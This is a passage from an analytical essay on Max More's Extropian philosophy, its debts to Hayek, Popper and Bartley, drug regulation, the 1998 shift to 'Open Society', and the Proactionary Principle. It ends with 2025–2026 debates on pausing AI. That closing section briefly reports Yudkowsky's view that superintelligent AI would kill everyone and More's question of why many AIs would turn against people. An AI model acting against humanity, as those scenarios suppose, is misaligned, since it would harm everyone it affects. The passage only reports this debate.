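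More hoped that governments would consult these odds when a policy depended on a technical forecast. Psychologists later tried a version of the scheme. Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015) quotes an Atlantic account of how the economist Anna Dreber and her colleagues read Hanson's paper and arranged betting markets for the Reproducibility Project, which repeated published psychology experiments. The markets reportedly worked well. This is encouraging evidence that betting markets work for questions an experiment can settle soon, but weaker evidence that they can forecast technologies that may be decades away.

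Hayek proposed in the 1970s that private currencies should compete with government money. More summarised the plan in a 1995 issue of *Extropy* whose cover showed a mock banknote for "Fifteen Hayeks". He argued that competition would force issuers to keep their currencies stable, whereas governments could pay for their own growth by creating money. *Reason* quotes his hope that anonymous digital cash would help by "making it harder for governments to control and tax transactions". The Extropians meant to use digital cash to escape regulation without first persuading a legislature to repeal it. Several of them later designed digital currencies, and Bitcoin Magazine's *How The Extropian Quest For Digital Cash Secured Our Trips* treats these designs as forerunners of Bitcoin.

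### Is a safety regulator a central planner?

More did not think that spontaneous orders were always better. He observed that nobody writes a good paper by waiting for the sentences to organise themselves, and that a spontaneous society contains many constructed orders. A drug agency could be one of them, so to reject it on Hayek's grounds, More needed to show that it harms medicine in the same way that a central planner harms an economy.

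Drug regulation somewhat resembles the central planning Hayek criticized, because an agency makes one decision for millions of patients whose circumstances differ. Someone with a few months to live may sensibly accept a risk that a person with hay fever would refuse. Knowledge of how much each of them fears the disease, the treatment and death is dispersed, and some of it is tacit. An agency that bans a drug for both patients makes no use of that knowledge.

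But the FDA does not direct all of medicine according to one plan. It does not tell companies which diseases to study or how many tablets to make. The questions it deals with are mostly scientific, such as whether a drug damages the liver. Hayek granted that well-chosen experts might be best placed to command such knowledge, though he added that someone would still have to choose them. Individual patients can hardly notice that a drug raises the risk of a heart attack from two in a hundred to three. Researchers have to run a trial to find out, and until they do, the price of the drug cannot reflect the danger.

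Hayek's argument therefore supports a narrower reform than the one More wanted. An agency could require trials and publish the results, but let informed adults take unapproved medicines. Private firms might also test drugs reliably without an agency, but showing this would require evidence about how such firms behave, which Hayek's point about dispersed knowledge does not provide.

More had two other arguments that depend less on the comparison with planning. In a note to the essay, he blamed the FDA's restrictions for many thousands of premature deaths a year and referred readers to the economist Milton Friedman. Testing that claim means comparing the deaths that delay causes with the deaths that unsafe drugs would cause, which requires no theory of spontaneous order. His other argument, about discovery, is closer to Hayek and to Popper's method of trial and error. A regulator who forbids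 an experiment never learns what it would have revealed, so mistaken bans are harder to detect than mistaken approvals.

The argument from discovery is most convincing when experimenters bear the risk themselves, and much less so when a modified microbe might escape from a laboratory. More's rule forbids interference with others, but restitution comes only after the harm and is worth little if the victims are dead or the culprit is bankrupt. If the rule also forbids serious risks to others, someone has to decide which risks are serious, and this is much of what safety regulators do.

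More seems to have recognised that the general issue, on which the case for abolishing the FDA depends, was unsettled. In *Re*, a message to the email list in August 1996, he repeated that spontaneous orders were especially valuable for whole economies and societies, but called the choice between the two kinds of order in particular situations "a fascinating question".

### Hayek's inherited rules and the redesign of human beings

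Hayek was also an awkward ally for people who wanted to remake human nature. In 1945, he wrote that people constantly rely on symbols and rules "whose meaning we do not understand", and that civilisation grew out of habits and institutions that had proved successful. Someone who abolishes an old rule because its purpose is unclear may lose knowledge that nobody wrote down.

The warning seems to apply to bodies too. More's own essay presents living things as spontaneous orders, produced by a long process that nobody directed. They may therefore contain solutions that nobody yet understands. For instance, one copy of the gene variant that causes sickle-cell disease protects against malaria. An engineer who removed it without knowing this could do harm where malaria is common. Yet More opened the essay by saying that transhumanists wanted to become more than mindless nature had made them.

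More answered that spontaneous order should constrain transhumanist goals. Extropians could want radical change, but they could not impose a design on everyone. Each person would choose his or her own alterations, and society would remain an order that nobody had planned. More also expected change to be gradual. He thought most people would keep a roughly human shape for the foreseeable future, and that new customs would have time to develop around new bodies.

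At the level of society, this is consistent with Hayek, who described competition as planning by many separate people. A person who plans an operation on her own body is no more a central planner than one who plans a business. Hayek's respect for inherited rules also did not oblige More to defend the FDA, because a legislature created it. Hayek thought people could improve what they had inherited, and said they were still far from making the best use even of the price system.

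The constraint is less helpful to the person on the operating table, because it settles who may decide, but the patient and the surgeon may still misunderstand the body they are changing. Many small experiments are safer than one large one, because a failure harms fewer people and others can learn from it, but the first patients still lack that knowledge. People also need standards for judging which changes are improvements. *About this Issue*, Cato Unbound's introduction to a debate on spontaneous order, points out that such standards seem to come from outside the order itself. More's standards, such as longer life and greater intelligence, came from the Extropian Principles, not from Hayek.

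More's rule against interfering with another person's path is least convincing when parents design a child. The child cannot consent to the changes and may pass them on to later generations. More left the decision to the parents and opposed authoritarian control over it. He did not explain how the rule protects a child whose path the parents have partly chosen before birth.

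## Why did "Open Society" replace "Spontaneous Order", and does the philosophy support the politics?

Max More posted version 2.6 of the Extropian Principles to the email list on 25 July 1996, and within days members were asking whether "Spontaneous Order" belonged among them. Removing it would have broken the acronym BEST DO IT SO, which the initials of the five principles spelled in More's order.

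### The debates of 1996 and 1998

More defended the principle, saying that people found it hard to grasp and that a healthy economy and polity needed it. Hanson replied that he had trouble seeing why it was central. He knew the subject well, since his own betting markets used prices to pool scattered knowledge.

Sarah Marr, another member of the list, doubted that every spontaneous order fits the Extropian ideal. A blood feud between two families, for example, can follow strict rules that nobody designed. She asked whether the Extropians should use the phrase as a general label for something good. Eric Watt Forste, who quoted her on 14 August, thought the idea was too new for outsiders to understand. The idea came mostly from Hayek, and people who had studied economics, biology or neural networks had attached it to their own notions of the good. Forste suggested either teaching the ideas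 behind the phrase, such as the use of local information, or finding other words.

Five days later, More wrote that after considering it for well over a year, he had decided to remove the principle. The idea caused confusion, and few people without a theoretical background understood it at once. It might also imply that Extropians liked all spontaneous orders and their results, which was Marr's objection. He planned to replace it with "Self-Ownership" and perhaps to cut the list to four principles, because a member had pointed out that most people cannot remember more than four or five.

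In September 1998, More asked the list to criticise a first draft of *Extropian Principles 3.0*, which still included "Spontaneous Order" among its seven principles. J. Maxwell Legg, who wanted neural networks to allocate goods without money, objected that a moneyless system need not be centralised. More agreed on 11 October. He still thought that markets of some kind were usually the best arrangement, and would be for quite a while, but he no longer wanted to make them an essential part of the principles. He thought Legg's system would be compatible with the principles if it could be made to work, but that a "Stalinist transhumanism" would not be, because it would forbid experiments. He therefore dropped "Spontaneous Order" and stopped describing markets as fundamental. Ten days later he announced a near-final text with "Open Society" in its place.

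More's reasons in 1996 were mostly about how people would understand the phrase, but in 1998 they were about what an Extropian had to believe. He still held the same view of markets, but now treated it as an opinion members could dispute rather than a defining principle. A follower of Bartley ought to treat an economic theory this way, though More did not put it that way.

Hughes's IEET essay presents the new version as partly a response to outside pressure. The writer Paulina Borsook had attacked More in 1996 for selfishness and elitism, and more non-libertarians were speaking up on the list. In 1997 the philosopher Nick Bostrom organised the World Transhumanist Association, which welcomed a wider range of politics. This may be part of the explanation, since More thanked Bostrom for comments on the drafts. But Hughes dates version 3.0 to 2000, and some of the trends he lists, such as European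 transhumanists' meetings in 1999 and 2000, came too late to influence a change made in 1998.

### What changed in the text

More revised the wording well beyond the one principle. The table compares passages from the two versions.

| Subject | Version 2.6 (1996) | Version 3.0 (1998) |
|---|---|---|
| Markets | The free market embodies spontaneous order, and its price signals make the best use of expert knowledge | No mention of the free market or price signals; a general preference for voluntary exchange |
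| Government | People are "evolving away from" democracy, as well as from feudalism and authoritarianism | The rule of law, applied equally to legislators and enforcers |
| Experts | No use for "central control by self-proclaimed experts" | No use for "coercive central control by self-proclaimed experts" |
| Hierarchies | Support for institutions that maximise autonomy, as opposed to rigid bureaucracies | Room for both, as long as individuals are free to leave |
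| Environment | "Market-mediated environmentalism" | "Non-coercive environmentalism" |
| Safety rules | Resistance to people who use state coercion to impose their judgments of safety | Resistance to coercion by anyone who tries to impose such judgments |

Adding the word "coercive" mainly affects how the principle applies to private bodies. Under version 3.0, experts may run a company or a club from the centre if the members consent. A law against selling an unapproved drug is still coercive, so the change did not reconcile the Extropians with the drug regulators that More had wanted to abolish in 1991.

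Popper's vocabulary largely takes the place of the earlier discussion of markets. More wrote that Extropians apply critical rationalism to society by keeping every institution open to improvement. He wanted people to reform institutions one at a time and try many solutions at once, which he called "social parallel processing". He also described law and government as means to happiness and progress, and refused to treat any economic structure as an ultimate end. This view of law fits badly with the principle of "Self-Direction" in the same document, where he called coercion unacceptable even for the good of the whole. Laws usually involve some coercion, so a reader who judges them by their results will sometimes accept coercion that More rejected there.

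More kept Hayek's argument about knowledge when he dropped Hayek's term "Spontaneous Order". He still claimed that no group of experts can understand and control a whole economy, and that good decisions need diverse sources of information. In version 2.6 he wrote that this diversity evolved "in spontaneous orders", and in version 3.0 that it flourished "in open societies".

More (2003) softened the language again in *Principles of Extropy*. In 1998 he had called the coercive suppression of bad ideas more dangerous than the ideas themselves. In 2003 he wrote only that it can be as dangerous, and he opposed "unnecessary" hierarchy.

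### Does fallibilism rule out control of technology?

Bartley's theory favours a liberal society up to a point. People who want to control others often claim to know best, on the authority of God, science or history. If no belief is beyond criticism, they cannot use any of these authorities to settle a question for everyone. Criticism also requires that people be free to speak, publish and propose alternatives.

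Liberals can also use Bartley's theory to answer the common charge that liberalism lacks rational foundations, which led the philosopher John Gray to give it up. A follower of Bartley can reply that no political doctrine has such foundations, and that people may still prefer limited government if it has withstood criticism better than its rivals. Jan Lester took this approach in *Escape from Leviathan* (2000), where he proposed that liberty, welfare and a market without a state do not systematically conflict, and then answered a series of objections. But Bartley's theory also allows a social democrat to hold the opposite thesis without proof. The two can settle their dispute only by examining the objections, and much of that work belongs to economics and history.

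The Extropians also needed to get from "no belief is beyond criticism" to "no authority should control technology", but the second claim does not follow from the first. When More wrote that he accepted no final intellectual authorities, he was writing about who can settle what is true. A regulator decides what people may do, and can do so without claiming to be infallible. Judges sometimes convict innocent people, which is a reason to have courts of appeal, but few people think it is a reason to close the courts.

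A regulator can therefore be one of the institutions that correct errors. It can publish its evidence and answer objections, and a court or legislature can overrule it. If doctors report that an approved drug is damaging patients' hearts and the agency withdraws it, the agency has corrected its own mistake. Fallibilism is a strong objection to an agency that hides its data or allows no appeal, but a much weaker one to an agency that does neither.

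More's strongest reply is his argument from discovery, that regulators notice mistaken bans less easily than mistaken approvals. Regulators could reduce this problem by allowing small trials or giving bans an expiry date. More's argument supports such reforms but does not show that regulation always does more harm than good.

Criticising an idea is also different from acting on it. A physicist can abandon a false theory without hurting anyone, but a test that exposes a flaw in a reactor's design may kill people living nearby. The need for criticism therefore supports freedom of speech fairly directly, while freedom to build and release any technology requires an extra argument about who bears the risk.

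### What Popper and Hayek allowed the state to do

Popper combined fallibilism with a large role for the state. In *The Open Society*, he argued that unlimited freedom destroys itself, because the strong can use it to take away the freedom of the weak. He thought they could do this with economic power as well as physical force, since an employer can exploit a starving worker without breaking the law. He therefore called for "economic interventionism" in place of unrestrained capitalism, including legal limits on the working day and insurance against unemployment, disability and old age.

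Popper also feared that a state with such powers might misuse them. He preferred general laws, which people can know in advance and legislators can correct, to orders that officials issue at their discretion. But he thought freedom depended on the state's protection, so he did not regard intervention as the opposite of an open society.

Max More borrowed Popper's method of piecemeal social engineering but added in version 3.0 that it should be done "on a voluntary basis". Popper's own examples of piecemeal engineering included health insurance and unemployment insurance, which a parliament can impose on citizens who voted against them. An Extropian could defend More's condition by appealing to individual rights, but not by citing Popper's account of how institutions improve through trial and error.

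Hayek was closer to More, because he expected competition to disperse economic power that Popper wanted the state to restrain. Even so, Hayek accepted safety rules, and wrote in *The Road to Serfdom* that a government could prohibit poisonous substances, require precautions in their use or limit working hours without destroying competition. He thought such measures should be judged by whether their advantages outweighed their social costs. He objected much more strongly to government control of prices and quantities.

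### How libertarian were the Extropians?

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote in *The Extropian Creed* in 2000 that the vast majority of Extropians were radical libertarians who wanted to abolish all or almost all government. He proposed the name "libertarian transhumanism" for their philosophy and reported that its doctrine excluded socialists.

Hughes had figures for the membership from a survey of the email list in February and March 2002. Of the respondents, 56 per cent identified as libertarian or anarchist, and another 15 per cent held other alternative views, mostly in favour of a minimal state. These figures support Goertzel's general picture, but not his claim about abolishing government, since many libertarians want to keep courts and police.

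Hughes also reports that More denied that extropianism was libertarian and considered it compatible with several kinds of open society. The denial is more credible because More had welcomed an economy without money in his message to Legg, two years before Goertzel's essay. Version 3.0 rules out theocracies and authoritarian or totalitarian systems, but does not mention socialists. A socialist who wanted to nationalise industry by law would still have trouble reconciling that aim with the passages on coercion.

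Goertzel and More were both largely right, because Goertzel was mostly describing the members and More the document. Hughes recognised this difference, calling the new principle much more moderate but noting that most people on the list remained staunch libertarians. He also thought the economics reading list still leaned towards a market without a state. In 2001 Natasha Vita-More had announced the Progress Action Coalition, a political group meant to defend technologies such as genetic engineering. Hughes expected real campaigning to weaken the members' anarchism, because they would have to acknowledge that the state pays for much of science.

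### What survived in the Proactionary Principle

The Extropians' next major statement on technology was *The Proactionary Principle*, a rule that regulators themselves could use. Max More based the first version largely on the Institute's Vital Progress Summit of 2004, where participants had criticised the precautionary principle. That version had seven parts, and by July 2005 *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) had ten, although its introduction gives the number as nine.

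Some of the parts rest on fallibilism. Under "Renew and Refresh", new in 2005, decision makers should set a trigger for reconsidering each decision once conditions may have changed. Under "Objectivity", forecasters should disclose their methods, appoint a devil's advocate and submit to review panels. More also defended "learning by acting", because people who halt a technology lose the chance to learn from diverse experiments. *Knowing and acting* (Holbrook and Briggle, 2013) describes the choice facing policymakers in similar terms. Some groups want to act and fix problems along the way, while others want to resolve them before anyone acts.

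Dispersed knowledge has a smaller role in the procedure. The "Openness" clause, also new in 2005, calls for input from everyone a decision may affect, and "Comprehensiveness" calls for attention to widely spread effects. But the procedure as a whole depends on a decision maker who can estimate, with help from "disinterested experts", the benefits of a technology that does not yet exist. Hayek's argument gives reason to doubt such estimates, whether they favour or oppose a restriction.

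Other parts have little to do with either idea. Econlib (2007) traces the whole discussion to opportunity cost, the value of what people give up when they choose one course over another. The opportunity cost of a restriction includes the progress it prevents, even though nobody sees that progress. The rule that known threats take precedence over hypothetical ones is even in tension with fallibilism, since the list of known threats may be incomplete and a new technology's dangers are hypothetical until someone suffers from them.

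More also placed the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a restriction. Bartley's theory cannot support this, because it does not require either side to justify its position. A legislature still needs a default when the evidence is inconclusive, and More chose freedom because he valued it. That choice is hard to reconcile with his 2006 journal article, which described the principle as biased against neither innovation nor caution.

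The proactionary principle was still far from the demands of 1991. It allowed restrictions when a harm was both probable enough and severe enough, provided the restrictions were proportionate. In 2006, More preferred industry standards, self-regulation and public scorecards, and warned that global regulation might impose the most restrictive policies on everyone. But he also wrote that regulatory agencies, "if involved", should follow the principle. The sociologist Steve Fuller later adopted it without the libertarian politics. In *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, a Breakthrough Institute interview, he argues for a "proactionary state".

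### More on AI

More has since applied this way of thinking to AI. Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, objected that More's essay on AI seemed to offer only a choice between stopping advanced AI out of fear and hurrying to obtain its benefits. The criticism has some merit because More's own principle allows for proportionate restrictions, which lie between the two.

In June 2025 More began a series in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, on the Singularity, the idea that machines more intelligent than people will transform the world very quickly. He argued that economics and other non-technical factors would slow the practical effects of AI. Prisco reports in *A conversation with Max More* that More also doubted that large language models would lead to superintelligence or soon solve ageing, and that he expected regulation and culture to delay adoption.

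Late in 2025 More attacked two arguments by analogy for a pause in AI development. One is based on the wartime fear that an atomic bomb might set off a runaway reaction, and the other on the ban on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. His main objection, according to Reletter's *Extropic Thoughts*, is that both cases involved small, controllable systems with quantifiable risks, whereas AI is global, diffuse and uncertain. This recalls the claim that no group of experts can control a complex society. However, a system that is hard to control may also be hard to repair, so the same facts can support more caution.

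On 9 January 2026 More debated the subject online with Vita-More, the researcher Anders Sandberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The organiser, the Human+ AI Project, presented it as a challenge to Yudkowsky's position. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), More stressed the risk of not using advanced AI, because everyone alive is dying of ageing and AI might help, which is again the argument from opportunity cost.

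An unsigned summary, Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), adds that More thought only a global authoritarian regime could prevent AI development. He also asked why many AIs with different training would all turn against people. He reportedly said that language models had not done anything truly novel, but AI systems have since proved long-open conjectures in mathematics, so that point no longer holds. Neither account has him citing Popper, Bartley or Hayek. He opposes central control as strongly as he did in the 1990s, but he now argues more from the harm of delay and the danger of tyranny than from a theory of knowledge.

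Yudkowsky once reasoned much as More did. He told Goertzel in 2000 that he was a libertarian partly because his parents had tried to guide his life with good intentions but too little understanding, and he thought governments failed their citizens in the same way. In 2026 he proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would bomb the data centres of any country that defied a ban on building superintelligence. If he is right about the danger, learning by acting cannot work, because nobody would survive the first serious error.

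Sandberg's distinction between computer viruses and nuclear weapons, reported in Stellar Moments, bears on this disagreement. Viruses do limited damage, so antivirus companies and independent hackers can respond to each new one, but nuclear weapons require control from above. Sandberg suggested that AI might lie between the two.
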